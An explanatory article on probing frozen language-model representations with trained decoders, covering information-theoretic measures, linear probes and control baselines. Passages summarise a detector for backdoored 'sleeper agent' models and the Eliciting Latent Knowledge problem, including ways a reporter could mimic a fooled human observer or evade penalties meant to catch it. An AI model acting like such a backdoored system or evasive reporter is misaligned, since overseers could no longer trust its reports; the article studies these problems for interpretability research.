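# Indirect supervision: reading frozen language-model representations by training a decoder on a task

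## How a decoder is trained to read a frozen model

Probing is a way to find out what information a trained neural network holds about its input. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records numbers it computes on the way to its output, and trains a second, much smaller model, called a decoder or probe, to predict some fact about each input from those numbers alone. If the decoder predicts correctly on inputs it was not trained on, the researcher would like to conclude that the recorded numbers contained the fact. People have used probing to look for the length of a sentence, the part of speech of a word and the carry in a column of digits.

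A decoder's correct answer does not by itself show that the model had worked out that answer. Suppose a language model has just read "17 + 25 =". A decoder trained on many lists of numbers recorded from inside the model is given the list for this prompt and outputs 42. The model may have already done the sum, in which case the list held 42 and the decoder read it off. But the list may have held only 17 and 25, which the decoder had learned to add, or the decoder may have memorised the answer after seeing this pair in training. In both of these latter cases the decoder learned the task, and its success is mostly evidence about the decoder rather than the model. The Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* has this worry as its subtitle, "Or did my probe just learn the task itself?"

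### Vectors, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A series of layers then updates the vector at every token position, each layer using that vector and the ones at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The vectors in between are called "hidden" only because they are neither the input text nor the output.

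In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied problems like "17 + 25", but with three-digit numbers, in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model with 26 layers. Gemma's tokeniser splits numbers into digits, so "17 + 25 =" would become 1, 7, +, 2, 5 and =. A vector at the 7 can't reflect the sum, because the model has not yet reached the 25. Sun and colleagues took their vectors from the equals sign, which is the first position after the whole problem and the last before the answer starts.

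The model's weights determine how each layer computes its vectors and, unlike the vectors, stay the same from one input to the next. In a probing experiment, the researcher freezes the weights so that training the decoder doesn't change the model. Otherwise, training could alter the layers until they computed the desired fact, and the score would measure the altered model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers for this reason, and blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network.

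*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tests how much freezing matters by comparing a model trained in full on questions about semantic roles (roughly, who did what to whom in a sentence) with one whose layers are frozen. It treats the gap in their scores as what full training added. The token embeddings, the vectors that tokens start from, stayed trainable in the frozen model because the input format used a separator marker in a way that was absent from its earlier training. This was a sensible choice, but it means task training could still change the model slightly.

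### From a task to a score

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the original model as $f$, the vector it computes at layer $l$ for an input $x$ as $f_l(x)$, and the decoder as a function $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$ to a predicted label $\hat z$. The vectors $f_l(x)$, recorded while the model's weights stay fixed, are the frozen representation.

The researcher first chooses a task and collects labels. For parts of speech, this takes annotated text; for addition, a short program can write both the problems and the sums. The label for an addition problem can be either the true sum or the answer the model goes on to give, and Sun and colleagues trained decoders for each. The researcher then runs the model once over every input and saves the vectors.

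It is less obvious which vectors to save, so researchers usually train a separate decoder at each layer and compare the results. Alain and Bengio did this with ResNet-50, an image classifier, and their probes' error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the accuracy of predicting the sum rises sharply at layer 16 and levels off around layers 17 and 18. A decoder for a sum such as 42 could therefore fail at one layer and succeed at another.

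If the label concerns a whole text, the researcher must also reduce many vectors to one (pooling), for example by averaging over positions or by taking the last token's vector. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, used the last token and found that wrapping the text in a prompt that asked for a one-word summary raised Granite-4.2-3B's validation accuracy from 37.5% to 50.1%, with the same layer and learning rate. A low score may therefore be due to how the vectors were recorded.

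Next comes the decoder. The simplest common form is a linear classifier,

$$g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the recorded vector, $W$ and $b$ are the weights to be learned, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities over the possible labels. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A multilayer decoder (an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) puts one or more nonlinear steps in between, which lets it combine parts of the vector in ways that no weighted sum can. It is also much larger. For vectors of 4,096 numbers and ten possible digits, the linear classifier has about 41,000 weights, while a network with one hidden layer of 512 units has about 2.1 million.

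Sun and colleagues used four decoders to predict the first digit of the answer. Linear regression, which predicts the digit as a single weighted sum and rounds it, did poorly at every layer. A linear classifier, a multilayer network and a "circular" probe all reached about 92% accuracy in the last four or five layers. The circular probe uses only two weight vectors to project the hidden vector onto a plane, where the angle $\theta$ of the projected point gives the digit as $10\theta/2\pi$. This probe was about as accurate as the much larger multilayer network, which suggests that the model arranges digits roughly in a circle.

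The researcher then tests the decoder on inputs it has not seen, which must be chosen with care. The numbers from 10 to 99 form 8,100 ordered pairs. If the researcher holds out a random fifth of these pairs, 17 + 25 may be in the test set, but 25 + 17 will most likely be in the training set, along with about seventy other sums that begin with 17. A decoder could then do well by memorising what each number contributes. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by splitting the integers themselves, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so that the test numbers were new to the decoder.

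Whether a decoder's score is high or low, such as Belinkov's hypothetical 87.8, depends on what it is compared with. The comparison could be the share of the most common label, the same decoder's score on a randomised network, or its score on a control task with random but consistent labels, which measures memorisation. It could also be the score of a dedicated model trained for the task without being restricted to frozen vectors. Even with a good comparison, success supports only a narrow claim. According to the Stanford NLP Group, it shows that the representation has features that a particular family of functions, trained in a particular way on a particular dataset, can use to predict the property on held-out examples better than a baseline representation allows.

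### Indirect supervision

In indirect supervision, researchers train a decoder on the labels of a task and infer from its success what the frozen representation contains. They use task labels because they don't know what the representation contains, so they can't label it with its true content. For the vector at the equals sign, the label 42 comes from arithmetic. The property sought is the information that researchers want to show the representation contains, and it need not be the label.

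Wallace and colleagues trained a three-layer decoder to output the sum of two numbers from their vectors. They wanted to know whether the vectors encoded each number's magnitude, but they gave the decoder no magnitude labels. Some of the vectors came from GloVe, which assigns a word the same vector in every context, so those vectors could not contain the sum and the decoder had to do the addition, as intended. Its success on new numbers is still evidence that the vectors encoded magnitude, because it needed the magnitudes to add them.

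In natural language processing, "indirect supervision" also has a wider sense. *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (Wang, Ning and Roth, 2020) covers any training signal that has nonzero mutual information with the correct label, meaning that the signal changes the odds of the label at least a little. *Indirectly Supervised Natural Language Processing* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how data for a related task can supervise a target task. One of its examples is textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), which can supervise many kinds of text classification. *Incidental Supervision* (2020) adds weak signals that exist in the data independently of any task and happen to correlate with the target task. All of this work aims to build better predictors and does not examine the content of frozen vectors.

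### Early studies, 2015 to 2018

Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The method took its present form over the next three years. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues trained classifiers on sentence vectors to predict how long the sentence was, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. With vectors from a recurrent network trained to reproduce its own input, the classifiers were 82 to 87% accurate on length, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common answer, and up to 91% accurate on word order, where chance was 50%. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image models that year, and by 2018 Conneau and colleagues, and Hupkes, Veldhoen and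 Zuidema, had published probing studies on sentence vectors and recurrent networks. These researchers were mostly curious about what opaque vectors contained. According to Belinkov, they largely assumed that a model uses the information a probe finds.

### Assumptions behind the inference

A researcher who concludes that a vector contains 42 because the decoder outputs 42 is assuming that the decoder had no other way to get the answer from its input. This assumption fails if the vector is recorded one token too late, at the 4 of "42", because the decoder can then get half of the label by recognising the current token. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) probes for carries and result digits in column addition, and it leaves result-digit probes at the answer tokens out of its main analysis for this reason. It keeps the carry probes there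 because the printed digit is not itself the carry. This is reasonable, but a decoder that could also read the two operand digits could work out the incoming carry by subtraction.

Solving the task must also require the property sought. If the label were only "odd" or "even", the decoder could get 17 + 25 right from the 7 and the 5, even if no vector contained 42. Sun and colleagues chose the hundreds digit of the sum because most of the model's errors fall there. In 327 + 471, that digit follows from the 3 and the 4 as long as nothing carries over from the tens. Their 92% is therefore evidence about the hundreds digit, but isn't enough to support a claim about the whole sum.

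Even when a task requires the property, success on it does not show that the frozen model has learned the property if the decoder could derive it itself. The Stanford NLP Group gives the example of training a network to classify a camera's pictures, which does not mean that the camera has learned image classification. The group prefers to compare probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, because the result depends on the probe's ability as well as on the representation it reads.

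Sun and colleagues tested whether their multilayer decoders were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5 the decoders recovered the individual digits of the operands with 88 to 100% accuracy, but they reached high accuracy on the sum only in deeper layers. If they had been adding the operands, they should have managed the sum at layer 5 too. This is good evidence that 560 training problems were not enough to teach a decoder to add whatever operands it found. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that deeper layers hold the operands in a more convenient form, or hold an unfinished sum that the decoder completes. Sun and colleagues conclude something close to the latter, that the decoders probably refine partial, noisy information about the result.

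A decoder can also exploit accidents of the dataset. If you draw pairs of three-digit numbers at random from all those with a sum below 1,000, about 23% of the sums begin with a 9 and fewer than 2% with a 2, so a decoder can beat one-in-ten guessing while ignoring the vector. Sun and colleagues removed this shortcut by balancing their problems over the digits. Language is harder to balance. Adi and colleagues included sentence vectors made by averaging word vectors, which discards word order. The decoder still identified which of two words came first in 70% of cases, probably because it also received the vectors of the two words, and some words tend to precede others in English. When the task was to tell whether a sentence contained a given word, a careless choice of negative examples led the decoder to memorise which words usually counted as present, and the group had to redesign the dataset.

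Concluding from a decoder's failure that a property is absent requires assuming that the decoder could have found the property if it were there. Adi and colleagues started from the premise that if no classifier can predict a property, the representation does not encode it, but they immediately softened this to "not encoded in a useful way". The weaker claim is safer because a decoder can miss a property that is present. With linear regression alone, Sun and colleagues would have wrongly concluded that Gemma's vectors lacked the digit. In an even starker case, Wallace and colleagues used a number's value as a baseline "vector", so that the property was present by construction, and their decoders still did badly on large ranges of numbers, whatever architecture they tried. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accordingly count "the property is not encoded"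 among the claims that low accuracy cannot support.

### Prediction and interpretation

None of these assumptions matters much to someone who only wants good labels for new texts, because the labels are equally useful whether the model already represented a property such as irony or the decoder inferred it from other features. At the Bank of England, Buckmann and Hill (2025, *Improving text classification*) fed sentences to a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, kept the final-layer vector of 4,096 numbers, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. On 17 classification tasks, including spam, irony and the tone of central-bank statements, this method often matched or beat GPT-4, their benchmark from late 2023. In most datasets, 60 to 75 labelled examples per class were enough to beat it.

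Someone who uses a decoder for prediction still has to care about shortcuts that will fail on later data. Mantha's system answers medical exam questions from frozen vectors, and its best version gets 46.0% right, where chance is 25.0%. Always picking the option that was most often correct in training, without reading the question, gives 28.1%. When Mantha paired questions with the options of other questions, accuracy fell to chance, as it should if the system uses the question. This check tests the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from the language model and how much from the trained parts on top, but a system built to answer exam questions doesn't need that distinction.

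Interpretation depends on that division because its conclusions are about the frozen model. The two purposes are easiest to confuse when the predicted label sounds like a description of the model's mind. Barez and colleagues discuss a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and dangerously afterwards. A single direction in the hidden vectors separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 99% (the chance that a triggered prompt scores higher than an untriggered one). MacDiarmid and colleagues, who built the detector in 2024, attributed this to the two groups of vectors being so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector works as an alarm, but its high AUROC is weak evidence that the model represents its dangerous behaviour along this particular direction.

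## Theory: when success says something about the representation

Whether a vector contains a sum or a part of speech depends on what "contains" means. Under the exact definition from information theory, a vector usually contains all the information about the label that the input text contained, whether or not the model has learned anything.

### Mutual information

The entropy of a label $Y$, written $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, measures in bits how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the vector. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a digit that is equally likely to be any of ten has about 3.3. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has the vector $R$. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

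$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid R).$$

If the vector determines the label, no uncertainty remains, so their mutual information equals $H(Y)$ regardless of how the vector encodes the label. For example, at the equals sign of "17 + 25 =", a vector that encodes 42 and one that encodes only 17 and 25 both determine the sum, so they have the same mutual information with it.

The data-processing inequality limits what a model can add. For any function $g$, $I(Y;g(X)) \le I(Y;X)$, because anyone who has $X$ can compute $g(X)$ and so can predict the label at least as well. A frozen model is a function of its input text $X$, which means that its vector $R = f_l(X)$ never holds more information about the label than the text does. Now suppose that the vector is lossless, so that some function recovers the text from it. The inequality then applies in the other direction as well, and $I(Y;R) = I(Y;X)$. Since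 the text "17 + 25 =" already settles the sum, every lossless vector computed from it does too, at the first layer as much as at the last. (For a model that reads from left to right, "the text" here means the tokens up to the vector's position.)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the natural goal of probing is to estimate $I(Y;R)$. Nobody knows the true probabilities needed to compute it, but a decoder gives a lower bound. If the decoder assigns probability $q(y\mid r)$ to label $y$, its average log loss is

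$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y\mid R)] = H(Y\mid R) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid R)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid R)\big)\big].$$

The last term measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Subtracting the decoder's loss from $H(Y)$ therefore gives at most $I(Y;R)$, and a better decoder comes closer. So a researcher should always use the best-performing decoder, however large. On this view, there is no difference between reading the representation and learning the task, so asking which one a decoder has done poses a false dichotomy.

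This position makes "contains" trivial, as Pimentel and colleagues themselves pointed out. They studied BERT, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the whole sentence. If BERT's vectors are lossless, we know without running any experiment that they hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Comparing them with a simpler baseline doesn't solve the problem. With perfect decoders, the advantage of BERT's vector over the bare word $W$ would equal $I(Y;X\mid W)$, the amount of information that the rest of the sentence adds about the word's label. This amount is a property of the language and doesn't depend on BERT.

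Their measurements did not match the theory. For part-of-speech tags in eleven languages, they trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best. In English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which 0.23 remained given BERT's vectors and 0.39 given fastText's, which assign each word one vector regardless of context. In Turkish, however, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. If BERT's vector determines the word, it must contain at least as much information about the tag as fastText's, but the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to finite training data, which made it hard for the decoder to identify the word from BERT's vector. The estimates therefore partly measured how difficult the information was to extract, and they ended by urging others to define "ease of extraction" properly.

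### Whether the vectors are lossless

Everything above depends on different texts giving different vectors, a property called injectivity. Pimentel and colleagues assumed it. They reasoned that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector. They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Counting is not enough to establish injectivity, because the averaged word vectors that Adi and colleagues used also have real-valued coordinates, yet "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average.

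*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) makes the stronger claim in its title. A standard argument makes such a claim plausible for models built entirely from analytic operations, meaning functions smooth enough to equal their own power series. For any two prompts, the difference between their final vectors is then an analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. If at least one setting of the weights separates the two prompts, weights drawn at random separate them with probability one. The same holds for all pairs of prompts together because there are only countably many. Averaged word vectors fail this condition because no weights separate the two sentences about the dog.

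The argument doesn't directly cover the common ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a kink at zero. It also needs an extra step to show that training doesn't move the weights onto the exceptional set. Finally, it applies to exact real numbers, but two vectors that differ only in the tenth decimal place may become identical when a computer stores them in 16 bits.

The claim can be true even though *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls typical language-model architectures non-invertible in the strict sense, because their components merge different vectors. For example, a layer that rescales every vector to the same length turns (1, 2) and (2, 4) into the same vector. But this loses information only if two real prompts produce those two vectors, and the same paper counts language models as invertible once the inputs are restricted.

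More importantly for probing, high mutual information can't be evidence of learning, because the argument also works for random weights. An untrained network is just as lossless as a trained one, so its vectors have as much mutual information with the sum, or with the part of speech.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, located the problem in an assumption about the observer. Mutual information describes what someone with unlimited computing power could predict. For such a person, an intercepted message in a breakable code is as good as the plain text, but for anyone else decryption makes the message far more informative. They therefore defined information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that the observer may use, such as all logistic regressions. Let $f[r](y)$ be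 the probability that predictor $f$ gives to label $y$ after receiving $r$, and $f[\varnothing](y)$ the probability it gives without any input. The usable information in the representation is the reduction in the best achievable loss:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big] - \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Y)\big].$$

The family must also allow a predictor to ignore its input, so the result is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If it includes only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, the formula gives the explained variance of a linear regression, up to scaling.

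Usable information is attractive for probing mainly because it does not obey the data-processing inequality. Computation can create it, as decryption does, so a model's fifteenth layer can have more usable information about a sum than its fifth. Xu and colleagues also proved that one can estimate usable information from a sample, with an error that typically shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size if the family isn't too complex.

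The definitions give different answers for the exclusive-or of two bits. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the label be $Y = a\oplus b$, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The representation stores the two bits separately, $R = (a,b)$. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, and $R$ determines $Y$, so $I(Y;R) = 1$ bit.

Logistic regression predicts the probability of $Y=1$ as $\sigma(w_1a + w_2b + c)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. With all three parameters at zero, it always predicts 1/2 and has a loss of 1 bit, the same as with no input. The derivatives of the loss at that point with respect to $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ are proportional to $\mathbb{E}[(\tfrac12 - Y)a]$, $\mathbb{E}[(\tfrac12 - Y)b]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\tfrac12 - Y]$. All three are zero because $Y=1$ with probability 1/2 given either $a$ or $b$ alone. Since the loss is a convex function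 of the parameters, this point is its minimum, and logistic regression extracts 0 bits.

A two-layer network can compute $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. As $a+b$ goes from 0 to 1 to 2, $u - 2v$ goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, which matches the label. Applying $\sigma$ to $k(u - 2v - \tfrac12)$ brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero as $k$ grows, so the usable information is 1 bit. If the exclusive-or is added to the representation as a third coordinate, logistic regression can extract the full bit by putting a large weight on that coordinate alone.

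| Representation | Mutual information | Logistic regression | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,\ b)$ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| $(a,\ b,\ a\oplus b)$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two rows correspond to the two vectors at the equals sign. One contains only the operands, and the other also contains the sum. Logistic regression distinguishes them, but mutual information and the two-layer network do not.

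Most probing studies report accuracy rather than bits, but accuracy can be misleading in this example. If the pair (1, 1) is slightly rarer in the training sample than the other three, logistic regression fits tiny weights that put every pair except (1, 1) on the correct side of 1/2. It then scores 75% on balanced test data, even though its probabilities all stay close to 1/2 and it has extracted almost no information.

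*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) restates the general point that a representation can hold a label in a highly nonlinear form, and so have high mutual information with the label but little usable information about it. It also defines conditional usable information, which is the information usable beyond some other variable and the basis of the conditional probing discussed with the controls. Neither version accounts for how much training data a decoder needs to reach its best loss, which description-length measures are meant to capture.

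### Choosing the family of decoders

Usable information makes "contains" meaningful again, but only relative to a chosen family of decoders. Belinkov observes that papers often refer to the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of information without defining these terms. Such a definition would have to come from the choice of family. A common argument for linear decoders, which Belinkov finds in the work of Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, is that a more complex decoder may infer features that the network itself doesn't use.

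*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) tries to justify this preference from the architecture of language models. A model's final step multiplies the last vector by a matrix to score every possible next token, and attention also moves information between positions through matrices. The paper proves that if such a linear step can read a feature from the vectors, then the relevant part of every vector lies in one fixed subspace, whatever the context, and a linear decoder can look for the feature there. However, the theorem assumes that a linear step can already read the feature, which is most of what one would like to know. A language model also has nonlinear networks between its attention steps, and these can compute an exclusive-or from two separate bits as easily as the two-layer decoder did.

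In their own experiment with a nonlinear reader, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output step with a multilayer network. In one run, this network reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing. The vectors contained the information and the network used it, but the linear probe missed most of it. In other runs, where the model arranged the numbers in a circle, the linear probe succeeded too.

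Linear readability also depends on how the researcher defines the labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nanda and colleagues probed a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate. When the labels were "my stone" and "your stone", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A stone's colour is the exclusive-or of whose stone it is and which colour is to move, and a linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or from those two bits. A researcher who had tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the model lacked a clear representation of the board.

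*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives a family of decoders from a consistency requirement. Suppose two language models give identical scores to every next token on every input. Their final vectors can still differ, because a model's output matrix can undo a rotation or stretch of its vectors. Write the two models' final vectors as $\gamma(x)$ and $\gamma_*(x)$ and their output matrices as $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda_*$, so that $\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x) = \Lambda\gamma(x)$. If the output matrices have full column rank, multiplying by a left inverse of $\Lambda_*$ gives $\gamma_*(x) = M\gamma(x)$ for a fixed matrix $M$. If the vectors also span the whole space, $M$ is invertible. If the output step has biases, the two sets of vectors can also differ by a constant shift, so the map between them is affine.

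They therefore argue that a family of decoders should be closed under affine maps. Otherwise, a property could count as accessible in one model and inaccessible in its behavioural twin. Many families meet this condition, including the family of all continuous functions, so they also require the decoder to be shallow, by which they mean that the possible scores form a finite-dimensional linear space. The only families that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear decoders have degree 1. The exclusive-or has degree 2, since $a\oplus b = a + b - 2ab$ for bits, so a quadratic decoder would extract the full bit from $(a,b)$.

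An unrestricted quadratic decoder for vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million coefficients per output score. Lee and Kondor use a compressed form built from products of linear functions. On a task about agreement between tokens, this decoder improved on linear decoders by 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. This result supports trying a quadratic decoder when a linear one fails.

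The claim that polynomials are the only consistent choice depends on how shallowness is defined. The family of multilayer networks of a fixed width is also closed under affine maps, since the first layer can absorb them. It is excluded only because the sum of two such networks may need a wider one, so the family isn't a linear space. The symmetry is also proved only for the final layer. Lee and colleagues make the same criticism of the main theoretical arguments for linear representations, noting that probes for sentiment, for instance, do best in the middle layers. Penalising large weights, as many researchers do, breaks the invariance too, because stretching the vectors changes which weights count as large.

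### Random features and reverse prediction

A linear decoder, which seems the cautious choice, becomes much more powerful when the vector is long and the model that produced it is nonlinear. Logistic regression can't compute an exclusive-or from $(a,b)$ directly, but it can if $(a,b)$ first passes through a large enough layer of random ReLU units. There are only four possible inputs, so once the layer has enough units to map them to four linearly independent vectors, every labelling of the four, including the exclusive-or, is a weighted sum of the outputs. The linear decoder then extracts 1 bit, although the random layer has learned nothing.

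Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state the general result, which follows from earlier work on random features. Let $z(x)$ be the quantities that someone wants to decode, such as the position of an object in a picture. If these are smooth enough functions of the input, in a sense that depends on the kind of random features, then for any permitted error $\epsilon$ there is a width beyond which a random feature map has, with high probability, a linear readout $W$ satisfying

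$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W f_{\mathrm{rand}}(x) - z(x)\|^2 \le \epsilon.$$

In the limit, then, linear decodability results from having many features. The proposition doesn't establish how many are enough, so whether a vector of a few thousand numbers is already close to the limit is an empirical question.

They also propose measuring how well the decoded quantities predict the vector. Their reverse score, $R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}$, is the share of the variance in the representation that a linear function of $z$ explains. Both directions of prediction work if a model has organised its vectors mainly around an object's position, but only the forward direction, from vector to position, works if position is just one of many things that one could read out of a large random expansion.

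In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues encoded points in a square as 256 random cosine waves and fed these to a small network. A linear decoder could recover the points almost perfectly from the untrained network by a width of about 100, and perfectly from networks trained to report the points, so an ordinary linear probe could not have distinguished any of these networks. Their reverse scores did differ. The untrained network's score levelled off near 0.2, while the trained networks, at a width of 1,024, scored 0.78 without a penalty on large weights and 0.99 with one.

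They then tested DINOv3-B/16, an image model pretrained without labels, on drawn scenes of people and animals whose positions they knew exactly. A linear probe explained 88% of the variance in the positions, compared with 33% for the same architecture with random weights. Much of that gap came from fixing the probe's penalty on large weights in advance. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained network's figure rose to 66%. The reverse scores were 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. A small set of quantities can't explain more variance than the few largest directions of variation, so they also calculated that ceiling. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained model's reverse score was 35% of the ceiling and the untrained model's was 5%.

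These results are good evidence that pretraining organised the vectors around position to some extent. A low reverse score is harder to interpret. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest was the best for decoding positions but had the lowest reverse score, presumably because it represented more information besides position. On two other image datasets, pretrained models had lower reverse scores than untrained ones, whose vectors varied in only a few directions. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore conclude from a low score only that the chosen quantities do not linearly dominate the representation. They leave language models to future work. The score would probably be low there for most properties of interest, because a vector has to support many predictions about the text. At an equals sign, for example, a carry could be present, learned and important while accounting for a tiny share of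 the variance.

### Translating the model or simulating the judge

A further problem arises when people can label only the easy cases. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look fine. An accurate predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere. The goal is to train a "reporter", a decoder attached to the predictor's internal computation, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

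People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter is trained on those. At least two reporters would get every training question right. The "direct translator" finds the variables the predictor uses to represent the world and translates them into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond occupies any point in the vault. The "human simulator" uses only the predicted footage and the actions to compute what a person who saw them would believe. Their answers differ only when a person would be fooled. Those are the cases where the answer matters, and the training data contains none of them. If the labels contain human mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does.

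None of the definitions above distinguishes these reporters. Both succeed on held-out questions of the kind people can check, and both use information the predictor holds, since it has to represent the footage to predict it. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for changes to the training that would favour the translator. They judge each change by its worst case, rejecting it if there is a single coherent scenario in which it fails, however unlikely.

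Better labels would catch some reporters that imitate a human observer, but not all. The person who operates the vault could try to fool other people and then supply the true answers, which would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that simulated an observer who checks every trick a person could think of would still pass. AI assistants could help people understand more, but the predictor may have learned things through training that no practical amount of assisted science would uncover. People could also search for the changes to their beliefs that best predict the footage, and adopt them. The best set of beliefs might not include the concepts "diamond" or "room", and then nobody would know how to answer the original question.

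The other remedies penalise the simulator for how it works. A penalty on complexity should help, because the simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning while the translator needs only a dictionary. But for a large enough predictor with unfamiliar concepts, the dictionary could be larger than the model of human reasoning. A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, but Christiano and colleagues found it more hopeful, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, whereas the simulator has to make its own. This penalty would favour the translator if the training questions required hard enough inference, and Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset could be built.

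They also considered penalising a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation, where the finished footage appears. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. But suppose the thief first fixes the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and then decides whether to steal the real one. The predictor can then work out what a person will believe before it works out what happens, so the penalty would favour a reporter that answers with the belief.

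Another penalty applies to reporters that work with many different predictors, because a simulator needs only the footage and would work with any of them. A simulator could evade this by memorising a simple description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers for all others. Checking that answers are consistent across similar situations would catch a simulator that treats each case separately, but a more elaborate one could give answers that look consistent. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could exploit this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find plausible.

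These scenarios show that success on checkable questions doesn't guarantee translation, but they don't show that simulation is likely. A small decoder on a frozen model has no room for its own model of human reasoning, but this is limited protection because language models learn from human text and may well already represent what a person would say. A linear decoder could then read that off. Suppose one coordinate of the vector holds what is true and another holds what a person would believe, each coded as +1 or −1, and they agree in every training example. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights splits its weight equally between them, so it predicts 50% when they disagree. If the model stores the belief at twice the scale of the truth, the belief contributes four times as much to the decoder's score, and the decoder's prediction matches the person's belief. *Eliciting Latent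 Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) studies the problem in real networks, using models trained to answer wrongly.

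## Controls: random labels, random encoders and the raw input

Researchers test what a decoder's score depends on by repeating the experiment with one part changed. They can replace the labels with random ones, the trained model with an untrained one, or the model's vectors with the input text. If the decoder does about as well after the change, its original score was weak evidence about the part they replaced.

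| Control | What stays the same | What changes | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Vectors and decoder | Every example gets a random label | The score is due to chance |
| Control task | Vectors and decoder | Every word gets one random label and keeps it wherever it occurs | The decoder memorised an answer for each word |
| Random-encoder baseline | Labels and decoder | The model has random weights | Training the model contributed nothing |
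| Input-only baseline | Labels | The decoder gets the text or plain word vectors | The label follows from simple features of the text |

### From shuffled labels to control tasks

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels among the examples and retrain the decoder. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports this control for decoders that sort hidden vectors into three "evidence states", in models that answer from retrieved documents. Across thirteen models, accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, which is about chance for three classes.

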